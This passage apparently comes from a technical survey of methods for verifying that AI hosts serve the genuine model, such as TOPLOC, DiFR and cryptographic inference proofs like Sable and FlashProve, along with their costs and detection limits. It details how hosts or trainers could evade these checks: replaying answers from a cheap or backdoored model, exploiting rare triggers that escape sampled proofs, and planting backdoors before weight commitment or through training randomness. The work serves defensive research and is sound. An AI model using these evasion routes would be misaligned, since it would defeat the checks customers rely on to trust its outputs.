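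The comparison allows for differences between honest servers by permitting up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size. Honest runs never had more than 28 mismatches across different chips, ways of splitting the model and versions of the attention software. Adding a hidden system prompt produced at least 67 mismatches, even when the prompt was only a short instruction to praise tacos. The researchers expect light fine-tuning and minor prompt edits to be much harder to detect, and they found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

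TOPLOC can also miss a backdoor, because it checks the hidden values that the original model produces for a given text, but not whether that model chose the text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a host could write the answer with a cheap model and then run it through the genuine one to create a valid record. A host could do the same with an answer from a backdoored model. DiFR covers this case by repeating the choice of each token with the shared seed. Neither method can help customers of a closed model, because the checker needs the weights.

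### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can show that committed weights produced a particular answer without the checker rerunning the model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token computation by Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. The proof is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It covers every generated token, the random sampling and where the answer stopped. Across the models he tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. For an open model, anyone can recompute the commitment from the public weights.

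At these prices, a customer might request proofs for only some answers. If the customer chose 1% of requests at random after receiving the answers, the average cost would be 0.06 cents per request of this size. A host that tampered with every answer would have a 95% chance of being caught within about 300 requests. But a host that used a backdoor only once would escape 99% of the time, so to protect against rare triggers, the customer would need a proof for every answer that matters.

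Sable proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the host has to serve that version. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, this version's most likely token matched the ordinary 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions. For the two Qwen3 models Solberg tested, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general knowledge and mathematics. The proofs also reveal some information about the weights. A closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so for now the system suits open models.

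Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as an ordinary server takes to process the same text. Solberg says the default proof checks only one token and does not cover random sampling.

Other systems save time by checking only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a full record of the computation takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM, an earlier system that proves every step, takes 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B. The faster method's proof is about 3.4 MB and reveals the values along a path through the network. Any one check could miss a change to a small part of the computation.

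Song's FlashProve-Next also relies on random samples, but it works with the ordinary version of a closed model and keeps the weights hidden. Proving one response from Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time. With the default settings, a host could skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the computation needed for a proof by about 6.6. Even then, a backdoor that changed one figure in a long financial report could go unnoticed, and Song excludes such small changes from the system's guarantee.

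A full proof would catch that altered figure if the host had tampered with the model after committing to it. If the trainer had planted the backdoor before the commitment, the proof would be valid even though the answer was wrong. Ruling this out also requires evidence about the training. The 2022 backdoor paper discusses proofs that a trainer followed an agreed procedure, but says these would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those alone can be enough to plant a backdoor.
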